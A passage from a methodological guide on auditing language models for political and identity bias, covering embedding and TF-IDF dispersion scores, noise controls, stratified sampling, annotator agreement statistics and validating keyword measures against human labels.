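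The last step is to repeat the analysis with a second embedding model, preferably one from a different family with better results on negation. Raw scores from two models aren't on the same scale, so the comparison should use the rankings and the direction of each change. Both models may still miss a word like "falsely".

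## Measuring how far responses differ from one another

An auditor can also measure how much a model's answers differ from each other, without defining a political axis. For example, the auditor asks the same question on behalf of a Muslim, a Catholic and an atheist, then measures how far apart the three answers are. The auditor doesn't have to decide which texts represent left and right, but the resulting number doesn't show in what way the answers differ.

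### Mean pairwise distance

The usual score is the mean pairwise cosine distance. For n answers with embeddings z₁ to zₙ, it is:

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)), summed over every pair i < j

Three answers with similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 have distances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, so D is 0.10.

A low value may mean that the model treats everyone alike, but a model that gives everyone the same refusal or the same stereotype also scores low. A high value may reflect prejudice, useful tailoring or chance.

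The average also doesn't show whether the differences are spread evenly or come from one answer. D is 0.10 when seven answers all lie 0.10 from one another, and also when six are identical and the seventh lies 0.35 from each of them, because only 6 of the 21 pairs then differ. Auditors usually want to know when a model singles out one group, so they should report each group's average distance from the others as well as D.

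Cen and colleagues used this score in their 2024 election audit to compare answers to prompts that began with statements such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". Across six models without internet access, they found a baseline distance of about 0.08. Some of that was ordinary variation, since answers changed from day to day even at temperature 0, which should remove randomness from a model's choice of words. But some differences reflected the stated identity. When a self-described Republican asked about healthcare, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned health savings accounts and tort reform, which it didn't mention to a Democrat.

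Length can also distort the score. Cen and colleagues left out prompts that asked for a sentence or a paragraph, because distances between those answers might reflect only their length. Their limit on response length cut off many answers from internet-connected models that were still restating the question, which made the answers look artificially alike.

### Four scores from the headline study

Raman and colleagues used four scores of this kind in their headline audit:

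- Fidelity is the cosine similarity between a generated headline and the full article.
- Framing shift is the difference in direction between the generated headline and the original one, relative to the article.
- Diversity is the mean pairwise distance among a model's headlines.
- Tension is the rank of the original headline's distance among those of the generated headlines for the same article, from 0 to 1.

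| Score | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | LLaMA 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.716 | 0.741 | 0.726 | 0.737 | 0.735 |
| Framing shift | 0.531 | 0.535 | 0.546 | 0.486 | 0.529 |
| Diversity | 0.120 | 0.043 | 0.057 | 0.134 | 0.069 |
| Tension | 0.374 | 0.297 | 0.310 | 0.268 | 0.246 |

The fidelity scores are very close together, and a high score doesn't show that a headline is accurate. Because embeddings handle negation poorly, a headline that repeats a rumour can score as faithful to an article that debunks it. The embedding model the team used for headlines also ignores everything after the first 384 word pieces by default. If the team ran whole articles through it, the fidelity scores measure similarity only to each article's opening paragraphs.

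The team doesn't print a formula for framing shift. One that fits the description subtracts the article's embedding from each headline's and takes the cosine distance between the results. Suppose that all embeddings have length 1, that both headlines have similarity c to the article, and that they have similarity s to each other. The formula then simplifies to:

shift = (1 − s) / (2(1 − c))

If s is 0.80, the shift is 0.37 when c is 0.73 and 0.50 when c is 0.80. Under this formula, headlines that stay closer to the article get a larger shift, even though they differ from each other by the same amount.

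A higher diversity score is not clearly better or worse than a lower one. Raman and colleagues write that low diversity may indicate ideological uniformity and that high diversity may indicate instability. They then count GPT-4o's high diversity in its favour without ruling out instability. Their prompts also asked for different styles, so some of the diversity comes from the model following instructions.

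They interpret Claude's tension score, the highest of the five, as a sign of substantial reinterpretation. But a rank of 0.5 would put the original headline in the middle of the generated ones, and Claude's score was the closest to 0.5. This suggests that the original was fairly typical of Claude's headlines, unless the average combines some very high ranks with some very low ones.

Framing shift and tension both use the editor's headline as a baseline, but departing from it isn't in itself a harm. Russia Today's headline was "Trump's running mate claims immigrants eat cats". A model that copied it word for word would have a shift of zero and leave the claim uncorrected. Adding "falsely" would move the headline away from the original but inform readers better. The Associated Press wrote "Trump falsely accuses immigrants in Ohio of abducting and eating pets", and deleting "falsely" would probably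 move the headline only a small distance from the original but make it much worse. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that departures don't always add risk and that newsrooms have biases of their own.

### GPF-LiveNews

*GPF-LIVENEWS* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), the most elaborate recent audit of this kind, tests whether models frame the same fresh news differently for different people. Using new stories makes it less likely that the test material was in a model's training data.

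Each test starts with a headline and short description from the BBC or Reuters. The program combines these with 42 identities: seven racial or ethnic groups, seven religious positions, eight categories of gender and sexuality, six of geography, nine of social or economic position, and five of politics. Every prompt begins with "I am" and the identity, followed by one of seven questions. The last column gives the average distance score for each type of question.

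| Prompt type | What the user asks about the article | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy/Action | Which actions or policies in it would affect my life? | 0.072 |
| Bias Check | Does it reinforce stereotypes about people like me? | 0.053 |
| Impact | How does it affect me? | 0.052 |
| Significance | Why does it matter? | 0.051 |
| Community Perspective | How does it affect my community? | 0.045 |
| Emotional Response | How should I feel about it? | 0.040 |
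| Worldview/Values | How should I interpret it, given my values? | 0.040 |

One model therefore gives 42 × 7 = 294 answers to each news item. The team sorts these into 42 bundles, such as the seven religious groups' answers to the policy question, and gives each bundle a dispersion score, the mean pairwise distance D. A second score measures how much the answers vary in sentiment, which a tool called VADER rates using a word list.

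The main study covers 23 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in 12 runs over four batches of news. It produced 3,718 bundles with both scores. Each model could contribute at most 42 bundles per batch, the number a single news item generates, so the results seem to come from only four news items.

| Company | Models | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | 0.041 | 0.032 to 0.050 |
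| Anthropic | 9 | 0.052 | 0.043 to 0.061 |
| Google | 7 | 0.056 | 0.040 to 0.072 |

The intervals all overlap, which doesn't by itself rule out a difference. But a standard t-test on these figures gives p-values of about 0.06 for OpenAI against Anthropic and 0.08 for OpenAI against Google, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. OpenAI did have the lowest average in all four batches, which is some evidence of a difference. The intervals reflect only the variation between models, so they don't show how much the results would change with other news.

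The averages also depend on which versions the team tested. Among models with nearly complete results, Google's models had both the lowest score (0.031, for a preview of Gemini 3 Flash) and the highest (0.081, for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite). Haque and colleagues warn against treating any of these figures as a permanent ranking.

### A "semantic" score that counts words

Haque and colleagues call their distance score semantic, but their settings list TF-IDF as the embedding. TF-IDF is a weighted word count. It gives each word in a text this weight in the standard version of the tool they name, scikit-learn's *TfidfVectorizer*:

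weight = count × (ln((1 + N) / (1 + d)) + 1)

N is the number of texts, and d is the number that contain the word. Words that appear in fewer texts get more weight per use. A mailing-list post, *The exact formula used to compute the tf-idf*, gives an example with three short texts, where the weight is 1.69 for a word in one text, 1.29 for a word in two and 1 for a word in all three. The method does not account for meaning, so "doctor" is as different from "physician" as it is from "banana".

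This matters because a model that hears "I am Muslim" may well repeat the word "Muslim". Suppose a model gives these two answers to a story about rents:

> As a Muslim renter, you may pay more, and many Muslim families will have less money for food.

> As a Catholic renter, you may pay more, and many Catholic families will have less money for food.

The answers share 15 words, each used once with a weight of 1. (The tool drops the one-letter word "a" by default.) "Muslim" appears twice in one answer only, and "Catholic" appears twice in the other only, so each has a weight of 2 × 1.405 = 2.81. The cosine similarity is 15 / (15 + 2.81²) = 15 / 22.9 = 0.655.

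| Version | Distance |
|---|---|
| Group named twice, as above | 0.345 |
| Group named once ("As a renter…") | 0.116 |
| Both names replaced with "[group]" | 0 |

Both users get the same information, but the distance between the two responses is large, and naming the group a second time triples it. The effect is smaller in longer responses, which share more words. Replacing the group names with a placeholder removes the effect.

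The auditor should report the score with and without masking, since the gap shows how much the group names contribute to it. The mask needs to cover variants such as "Muslims", but probably not words like "mosque", which may reflect a real difference in content.

The system prompt, an instruction placed before every question, makes this problem worse. It described each model as an expert on how news affects demographic groups and instructed it to write short, empathetic descriptions of the impact and avoid generic statements. A model that followed these instructions well would name the group and tailor its answer, which would raise its score.

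Haque and colleagues checked whether TF-IDF was responsible for their results by recalculating the scores with embeddings from a sentence encoder. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.82, and the policy question still ranked first. This agreement suggests that synonyms didn't distort the TF-IDF scores much, but it doesn't rule out distortion from group names, because a sentence encoder also responds to them. The team reports no test with the names masked.

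### Noise and control prompts

To allow for the ordinary variation in a model's answers, Haque and colleagues define a noise score, N, which is the mean pairwise distance between repeated answers for one identity, averaged over the identities in the bundle. The corrected score is:

S = max(0, D − N)

The subtraction makes sense because answers for different identities contain the same random variation as repeated answers, plus any effect of the identity. Replacing negative results with zero makes less sense if an auditor then averages them. If identity has no effect and chance produces differences of −0.01 and +0.01, the corrected scores are 0 and 0.01, and their average is 0.005 instead of zero.

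The team also specified several control conditions, and its appendix reports results for all of them:

| Condition | Distance score | Sentiment score | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real identities (main study) | 0.050 | 0.513 | 3,718 |
| No identity | 0.018 | 0.496 | 644 |
| Random labels, such as "Group A" | 0.023 | 0.501 | 1,288 |
| Repeats of the same prompt | 0.014 | 0.492 | 504 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.048 | 0.511 | 1,854 |
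| News unrelated to identity | 0.039 | 0.507 | 1,260 |
| News related to identity | 0.058 | 0.519 | 2,458 |

At first sight, these results support the measure. Paraphrasing the prompts barely changes the score, and real identities produce much more variation than repeats do. Subtracting the noise from the main score leaves 0.036.

But that is a single figure for all 23 models, and the team doesn't report corrected scores by model or company, where they matter most. The average noise of 0.014 is about as large as OpenAI's lead over Anthropic (0.011) or Google (0.015), so the order could change if one company's models vary more between repeats.

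The random labels don't test for repeated names either. By default, scikit-learn drops one-letter words, so "Group A" and "Group B" both become "group". If the team kept that setting, a model could repeat its label in every sentence without raising the score. Made-up names of normal length would be a better control.

The result for prompts without an identity is hard to interpret. Its count, 644, equals 23 models × 4 news items × 7 questions, which suggests one answer per combination. Measuring a distance requires two texts, and the team doesn't explain what it compared.

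Scores for news unrelated to identity were still fairly high. In a case study of an American football result, some models told users that the sport was popular in Hispanic communities or that the comeback fitted conservative values. One answer to a Hispanic user mentioned stereotypes about conservatives, apparently by mistake. A dispersion score can help find such answers.

The sentiment scores raise a more basic doubt. Repeated answers hardly differed in wording, so VADER should have rated them almost identically, but their sentiment score was 0.492, nearly as high as the score for real identities.

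A possible explanation is that the published averages aren't the scores the team describes. The formulas for the averages use symbols that the paper never defines. As a secondary check, the team sorted each bundle into two clusters and calculated a silhouette score. A silhouette is high when answers lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other one, however small the differences are. Sentiment ratings of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 have a silhouette of 0.86, and so do ratings of 0.801, 0.802, 0.808 and 0.809.

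Silhouette scores would explain both the high sentiment scores for repeats and the distance scores of around 0.05, which is very low for TF-IDF distances between freely written answers. This is a guess, because the appendix describes the main score as TF-IDF dispersion, but the team has released its scripts, so anyone can check. If the guess is right, a higher average means that answers split more cleanly into two clusters, not that they lie further apart.

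### Testing for chance by shuffling

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025), an audit of gender bias in feedback written by language models, allows for ordinary variation differently. The researchers measured the average distance between matching pieces of feedback for two groups, then shuffled the group labels 5,000 times and recalculated the distance each time to see what values would arise if the labels made no difference.

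The shuffle as described also separates matching pieces of feedback, so the shuffled distances include differences between unrelated pieces. An auditor of news answers can avoid this by shuffling only among answers to the same question about the same item. With seven identities and five repeats of each, there are 35 such answers. The auditor calculates D − N, then shuffles the identity labels among the 35 answers and recalculates D − N, repeating this a few thousand times. If the original value exceeds 95 percent of the shuffled values, the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

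### Does a larger distance mean more bias?

Haque and colleagues didn't have anyone annotate the answers. They recognise that a high score may reflect stereotyping or a legitimate difference in how news affects people, and that a model can score low by answering everyone equally badly. They intend the scores only for selecting bundles for people to review, but even this use assumes that the most distant answers are the most likely to contain a problem, which the study doesn't test.

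Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *The Missing Minimal Pair*. They measured stereotyping by comparing how readily a model continues "boys" and "girls" with a phrase such as "are good at math" and with its opposite. They then reworded the phrases and checked whether larger changes in the text came with larger changes in measured stereotyping, using nine models in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese.

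Textual similarity was barely correlated with the change in stereotyping, with rank correlations between −0.11 and 0.06 across all 36 combinations of model and language. Four of the similarity measures were based on shared words or characters, and two on neural embeddings.

Stepanova and colleagues take this as evidence that their stereotype measure is robust to rewording, but another of their tests is less favourable. They split each stereotype's paraphrases into two random halves and ranked the stereotypes by each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.68 in English and 0.56 in Chinese. Rewording changed the scores, but the size of the change had little to do with how different the text looked.

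The experiment is a limited guide to auditing. The team had already discarded paraphrases with an embedding similarity below 0.7, and a narrow range of similarities tends to weaken any correlation. The experiment also measured the probabilities that models assign to set phrases, not the answers they write freely. Still, it gives auditors a reason to send some low-scoring bundles to human readers too, who may find a serious difference in a single word.

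## Producing human labels to check against

Auditors check a measure against human labels, so any carelessness in the labelling carries over into every score that depends on it. *In Validations We Trust?* (Song, Tolochko and colleagues, 2020) examines how imperfect human labels affect such checks in political communication, where researchers often don't verify the labels' quality.

### Drawing the sample

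A simple random sample, which gives every output the same chance of selection, works badly for rare features. If 2 percent of headlines repeat a rumour without correcting it, 200 random headlines will contain about four that do, too few to tell whether a measure catches most of them or half.

Auditors can instead sort the outputs into groups, called strata, and draw at random within each. This lets them take extra texts that are likely to have the rare feature, and enough texts from each model to check each model separately. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) shows that well-chosen strata can make an estimate more precise without extra human coding.

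Nobody knows the true labels yet, so the auditor needs a rough guide for sorting the texts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for flaws in tests of AI agents, and aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) sorts texts by how three language models voted on them. Both samples include texts that the software didn't flag, because an auditor who read only flagged texts would see the false alarms but none of the misses.

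The auditor has to record each text's chance of selection, because the sample no longer resembles the whole. Suppose that a word list flags 100 of 1,000 headlines as uncorrected, and people read 50 of those and 50 of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All headlines | 100 | 900 |
| Headlines read | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 2 | 1 in 18 |
| Weight of each headline read | 2 | 18 |
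| Uncorrected, according to the readers | 40 | 2 |
| Estimated total uncorrected | 80 | 36 |

Without the weights, 42 percent of headlines appear to be uncorrected and the list appears to catch 40 of those 42, a recall of 95 percent. With the weights, the estimated share of uncorrected headlines is 11.6 percent and the estimated recall is 80 / 116, or 69 percent. The weighted recall depends heavily on the two uncorrected headlines that readers found among the unflagged ones. If they had found three, it would have been 60 percent. An auditor who cares about misses should therefore read more of the unflagged texts.

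Sampling weights can get large. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) checks software that removes signs of race from documents used in criminal charging. The researchers selected short documents with a probability of about 1 in 26 and long ones with a probability of about 1 in 140, so an error in one long document counts as about 140 errors. They wanted 80 short and 20 long documents but got 78 and 25 because they selected each document independently at random. Drawing a fixed number from each stratum avoids this mismatch.

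Weighting cannot correct for texts that had no chance of being selected. *Counting Under Disagreement* reports 391 such texts, and an auditor should publish the number for their own audit.

### Keeping design and test labels apart

An auditor who reads 100 headlines, notices that the word list misses "hoax" and adds it will get a better score on those headlines, but perhaps not on new ones. Choosing the version of a measure that scores best on a sample has the same effect. If 20 versions are each right 75 percent of the time and make unrelated errors, the best of them will score around 86 percent on a sample of 50 headlines by luck alone.

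Raman and colleagues describe no separate set of labels for testing the headline study's keyword rules or its left–right axis, so both have this weakness.

Mohl and colleagues developed their scanners on one set of transcripts, then froze the scanners and tested them on another set. Real flaws were scarce, so they added artificial examples to the first set, but not to the second. Where both sets drew on the same benchmark, the tasks were different.

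Audits of headlines need the same precaution. If the design set contains one headline about an article and the test set contains a near-copy, the auditor is partly testing on the design data. Auditors should therefore split the headlines by article, or by news story if they want to know how well the measure works on stories outside the design set.

### Labelling the texts

1. Remove the model's name and the automatic score, and shuffle the texts. Annotators who know that a headline came from a Chinese model, or that the software flagged it, may look harder for a problem.

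2. Decide how much context to show. Joseph, Friedland and colleagues (2017) found that people labelling political positions in tweets gave noisy answers with too little context, while strong context could outweigh the tweet itself. An audit of what headlines tell readers who never open the article should show only the headline.

3. Pilot the codebook on texts outside the test sample.

4. Have at least two people label each text without consulting each other. If there's too much to read twice, they can both label a random part of it.

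5. Calculate agreement from these first labels. After a discussion, agreement will be close to perfect and will reveal nothing about how clear the task was.

6. Resolve the disagreements by discussion or with a third annotator, and keep the original labels. A discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also just show who argues best.

Mohl and colleagues let their graders see the scanners' output on the test set. The output pointed to some problems in long transcripts that people would have struggled to spot alone. But the graders may also have adopted some of the scanners' judgments, which would make the scanners look better than they are. If graders labelled the transcripts before seeing the output, then recorded every label they changed after seeing it, they would still benefit from the scanners and the changes would show how the output influenced them.

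### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators will agree on some texts by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds what luck would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of texts on which they agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each had given out the same number of yeses and noes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. These are two cases of 100 headlines:

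| | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 50 | 3 |
| Both say no | 30 | 87 |
| Only the first says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement | 0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52 | 0.08² + 0.92² = 0.853 |
| Kappa | 0.28 / 0.48 = 0.58 | 0.047 / 0.147 = 0.32 |

Agreement is higher for the rare feature, but kappa is much lower. The low kappa reflects a real problem for an auditor looking for that feature, although some researchers dismiss such values as a quirk of the formula. At least one annotator saw the feature in 13 headlines, but the annotators agreed on only three of those. The 90 percent agreement comes almost entirely from headlines in which no annotator saw it.

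A low kappa is still ambiguous without the counts. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), three reviewers judged whether themes were appropriate for a set of posts, and their kappa, in a version for more than two annotators, was 0.207. For comments, two reviewers had a kappa of 0.070. If the reviewers approved nearly every theme, they could have agreed most of the time and still got these values. They also didn't see the program's predictions, so it's unclear how they could judge whether its themes were appropriate.

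An audit should report kappa for each question, because an average can hide questions with low agreement. Raman and colleagues report a high mean kappa of 0.802 across their 16 yes/no questions. But the mean would be the same if 14 of the questions had a kappa of 0.87 and the other two had 0.33, and those two could easily be the ones that call for judgment.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

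α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected from randomly reassigning the same labels. For the common feature above, 120 of the 200 labels are yes and 80 are no. The probability that two randomly drawn labels differ is 2 × 120 × 80 / (200 × 199) = 0.482, so alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.482 = 0.59. For the rare feature, alpha is 0.32.

With two annotators and yes/no labels, alpha and kappa give nearly the same value. Alpha is more useful when there are more than two annotators, when some annotators skipped texts, or when the labels form a scale. On a scale from left to right, for example, alpha can count a one-step disagreement as less serious than a four-step one.

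For their left–right ratings, Raman and colleagues used a Spearman correlation, which ignores constant differences between annotators. If one annotator rates four headlines 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, although the annotators disagree about every headline. Alpha is 0.71 if the steps between ratings are treated as equal.

Neither statistic measures accuracy. Two annotators who are each right 89 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, will agree on about 80 percent of yes/no labels. Hardy warns in *All that Glitters* that common measures of label quality can miss errors in "gold" labels.

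### How many labels are enough?

Suppose that a measure matches the human label on 80 percent of 134 headlines, the number in the headline study's sample (120 generated and 14 original). The 95 percent interval for its accuracy on similar headlines runs from 72 to 86 percent. (The intervals here use Wilson's method, which works better on small samples than the simplest formula.)

Recall is much harder to pin down, because only the true items count. At the study's overall rate of 18.5 percent, about 25 of the 134 would be uncorrected, and a measure that caught 20 of them would have a recall of 80 percent with an interval from 61 to 91. Here is what larger samples would achieve:

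| True items in the sample | Interval for a recall of 80% | Random texts to read if 18.5% are true | If 5% are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 61–91% | 135 | 500 |
| 50 | 67–89% | 270 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 71–87% | 540 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 74–85% | 1,080 | 4,000 |

Comparing models is even harder. If the team sampled the five models equally, each contributed 24 generated headlines, of which four or five would be uncorrected. That is far too few to tell whether the keyword rules miss more of one model's failures than another's.

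Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed cases of each flaw. If one in ten transcripts had a flaw, finding that many would mean reading 1,000 random transcripts. They sampled extra flagged transcripts but still fell short. One scanner's recall was 0.74, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.

The sample must also be large enough for an auditor to draw a conclusion from finding nothing. If 5 percent of outputs have a flaw and readers notice it 80 percent of the time, a reader has a 4 percent chance of finding it in any one random text. The chance of finding no case in 75 texts is 0.96⁷⁵, or just under 5 percent. An auditor who reads 75 random texts and finds nothing can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 5 percent, but not that it is zero.

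*A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends starting with a couple of hundred labeled texts for a yes/no task and prioritizing label quality over quantity. That number suits common features, such as its example of whether a newspaper article discusses politics. The advice on quality applies more widely. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* shows that when human labels are noisy, corrections based on them move estimates toward the wrong value, and adding more labels doesn't remove this error.

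### Headlines from the same article

These calculations assume that each headline provides independent information. But the 134 headlines come from 14 articles, and a word list that gets one headline wrong will probably get others about the same article wrong too.

Survey statisticians estimate the loss with this formula:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

n is the number of headlines, m is the average number per article, and ρ measures how similar the errors within an article are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With n = 134 and m = 9.6, a ρ of 0.3 gives an effective sample of about 37. This widens the interval for 80 percent accuracy from 72–86 percent to about 65–90 percent. The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and 14 articles are too few to estimate ρ well.

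Labelling more headlines from the same articles would help very little, and adding articles would help much more. With the same articles, the effective sample at ρ = 0.3 could not exceed 14 / 0.3, or about 47, however many headlines were labelled.

### Does it matter who annotates?

Annotators' political knowledge can affect how they label a text. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from election manifestos and attached party names at random. The coders were more likely to code a statement as pro-immigration if it carried the Greens' name, while the names of mainstream parties had no effect.

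According to the abstract, coders chose the anti-immigration category less often when they saw the name of a populist radical right party, which is the opposite of what one would expect. But *Whose truth is it anyway?* (Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) describes coders as choosing it more often.

Their own experiments used samples of 2,000 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Participants saw either a clear statement, such as "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult", or a vague one, such as "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders". Some saw "X" instead of the party's name. Participants then said what position the statement expressed.

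Nearly everyone read the clear statements correctly. Most people also found a position in the vague ones, although strictly speaking these contain none. People far from the party ideologically did about as well as those close to it, and on vague statements the differences by ideology were small and inconsistent between countries. Replacing the party's name with "X" raised the share of correct answers on vague statements by about 15 percentage points, in an analysis the team hadn't planned in advance. Removing the name didn't reduce differences by ideology, so it seems to have misled people across the spectrum.

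Other studies do find differences between groups. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) reports that labels on American images and Dutch texts differed significantly by annotators' gender and political identity. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), Republicans and independents were more likely to label posts about US elections as conspiracy, sensationalism or speculation. These effects were generally small, and with only 34 workers, a few people with unusual labeling habits could account for some of them. *DpgMedia2019* (2019), by contrast, found no significant difference between left-leaning and right-leaning readers who rated Dutch news for partisanship.

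Personal experience may matter more when the question is about prejudice. *Agree to Disagree?* found that crowd workers affected by marginalization, or aware of it, labelled racism differently from others. The paper calls this effect causal, but researchers can't randomly assign such experience, so other differences between the workers may contribute. An audit that asks whether a headline about Haitians is racist should still include some Haitian readers.

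Annotators' views can also end up in software trained on their labels. Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024), in *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, tested their own Polish model, which rates how positive a text is from 0 to 100. The model gave politicians' names alone scores from 42 to 57, and party explained about half of the variation. When the team retrained it without texts mentioning these politicians, the gap between the ruling party and the Civic Coalition fell from 5.8 points to 1.6. The team blames the annotators' politics. But retraining also removed what those texts said about the politicians, so the test can't show whether the bias came from the annotators or from the texts themselves.

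### Experts and crowd workers

Experts can learn a long codebook and recognise an indirect reference to a policy, but their knowledge doesn't always help. In the experiments by van der Velden and colleagues, better-informed people were correct more often than others in the Netherlands but less often in the United States, perhaps because they read positions into vague statements.

Texts labelled by experts also need a second coder. According to *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*, nearly every coding in the main international collection of party positions came from one person coding the text once.

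The two authors who annotated the headline study's sample knew the categories very well, which probably raised their agreement. Two outsiders working from the written questions would have better tested whether the categories are clear.

Researchers can afford to collect many readings of each text by hiring crowd workers, who do small tasks online. Crowd workers' labels of how Austrian election news evaluated politicians were about as reliable and valid as those of trained coders. But van der Velden and colleagues note that crowd workers tend to be younger and more liberal than the public, and that a growing number use chatbots to answer. An auditor who checks a language model against their labels may therefore be comparing it with another language model.

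### Is disagreement error or information?

The traditional view is that each text has one correct label, and that annotators disagree because they made a mistake or received poor instructions. On this view, the auditor should improve the codebook, retrain the annotators and settle on a single label for each text. Without a single label, it is hard to say what precision or recall means.

The opposing view, called perspectivism, holds that some disagreement reflects real differences in how people understand a text. Settling on the majority's label then just favours whichever group supplied the most annotators. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, argues for keeping the whole range of labels on questions of evaluation, and for a single label on questions of fact. She separates the causes of disagreement by what can be done about them:

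| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Categories overlap | Improve the categories and instructions |
| The material is unclear or incomplete | Improve it or leave it out |
| The form or interface restricts answers | Redesign the task |
| Some annotators are less accurate | Give their labels less weight |
| Groups evaluate the text differently | Keep the labels and model the groups |

An average rating can completely hide disagreement between Democrats and Republicans. Suppose that 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans rate two headlines from −2 (left) to 2 (right). Everyone rates the first headline 0. Every Democrat rates the second 1, and every Republican rates it −1. Both headlines average 0, although the raters considered only the first one neutral.

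Perspectivism is less convincing for correction. Some readers may believe the Springfield rumour and consider "Trump falsely claims" unfair, but the headline still calls the claim false. Recording their objection as an alternative answer to "Does the headline call the claim false?" would confuse that question with whether the headline is fair. Even for slant, groups may differ because the codebook is vague, so it makes sense to clarify the instructions first and see what differences remain.

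Van der Velden and colleagues suggest choosing a labeling method according to the claim. A comparison of what news outlets publish needs one consistent definition and trained annotators, while a claim about how the public understands the news needs the public's various readings. The headline study's correction rates require a single label, but its claims about freedom of thought concern readers, whom two annotators can't represent. A gap between one Democrat and one Republican may reflect the two individuals rather than their parties.

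## Testing a measure against human labels and other evidence

An auditor who has test labels that weren't used to build the measure can easily calculate how often the measure is wrong. Most of the work is deciding beforehand what to compare and reading the errors afterwards.

### Running the comparison

1. Freeze the measure, including its word list, negation rules and thresholds, and date the file. A threshold is the score above which a text counts as flagged. Raising it usually improves precision and lowers recall.

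2. Make a separate two-by-two table for every category and every model.

3. Calculate precision and recall from each table, with intervals. If 6 of 134 headlines call a statement racist and the word list finds 5 of them, recall is 83 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from 44 to 97.

4. For graded scores such as slant, calculate a rank correlation with the human ratings, separately for each model. A high overall correlation can hide failures within groups, as *The Progress Illusion* (2025) found for language models that grade other models.

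5. Read the errors and sort them by cause, such as negation, quotation or a missing word. Some will turn out to be the readers' mistakes. If the auditor corrects those, someone should also recheck a random sample of the texts on which the readers and the measure agreed, because rechecking only the disagreements can only improve the measure's score.

The auditor should report the score from before any repairs that these errors suggest.

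### What one overall figure conceals

Raman and colleagues compared their keyword rules with the human labels on their sample of headlines. The rules had an accuracy of 0.786, a precision of 0.774, a recall of 0.813 and an F1 of 0.793. These scores would be decent for a single question, but they pool all the categories.

Three invented questions, each asked about 100 headlines, give almost the same totals:

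| Question | Yes, according to readers | Flagged by the rules | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions ethnicity? | 70 | 70 | 69 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Calls the claim false? | 55 | 59 | 47 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Perpetuates the claim? | 25 | 29 | 6 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| All three together | 150 | 158 | 122 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The overall accuracy is 0.79, but the easy question about ethnicity raises it. The rules for the third question do worse than flagging headlines at random, which would be right 25 percent of the time.

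The published figures offer some evidence of how the team combined its categories. If they come from one pooled table in which a share p of all labels is "yes", then missed "yes" labels make up 0.187p of all labels, and false alarms make up 0.813p × (1/0.774 − 1) = 0.237p. The two must add up to the overall error rate of 0.214, so p is about 0.50.

Half is a lot for questions that include whether a headline calls Trump's statement rambling, racist or extremist. Perhaps the team wrote rules for only some of its 16 questions, or scored each question separately and averaged the results instead of pooling the labels. Either way, readers can't tell how well the rules identify uncorrected headlines, and the study's main comparison of models depends on that.

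That comparison also needs separate figures for each model. Suppose two models each leave 20 percent of their headlines uncorrected, but the rules detect 95 percent of one model's corrections and only 85 percent of the other's, because the second model often uses a word that isn't on the list. If the rules make no other mistakes, the measured rates will be 24 and 32 percent. In the headline study, the best and worst models were 12 points apart, so unequal errors of this size could produce much of the ranking.

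### Why a list may fail on a model's prose

Raman and colleagues' word features tracked human slant ratings much less closely for the models' headlines (0.444) than for the journalists' (0.853). Although there were few original headlines, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time.

Word choice may carry less information in a model's headline than in a news outlet's. That is more likely to be the main reason than missing vocabulary, since the team read 120 generated headlines before designing its measures. When the Guardian wrote that Trump "rambles falsely", or The Haitian Times called his claims racist, the wording reflected how the outlet saw the story. A model may write "baseless claims" above any article on the subject because that is its stock phrase. The prompts also encouraged uniformity, as half of them asked for Associated Press style and a third for a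 "clear, unbiased" headline.

A narrower range of slant would also lower the correlation, even if the measure's errors stayed the same size. In the simplest case:

r² = V / (V + E)

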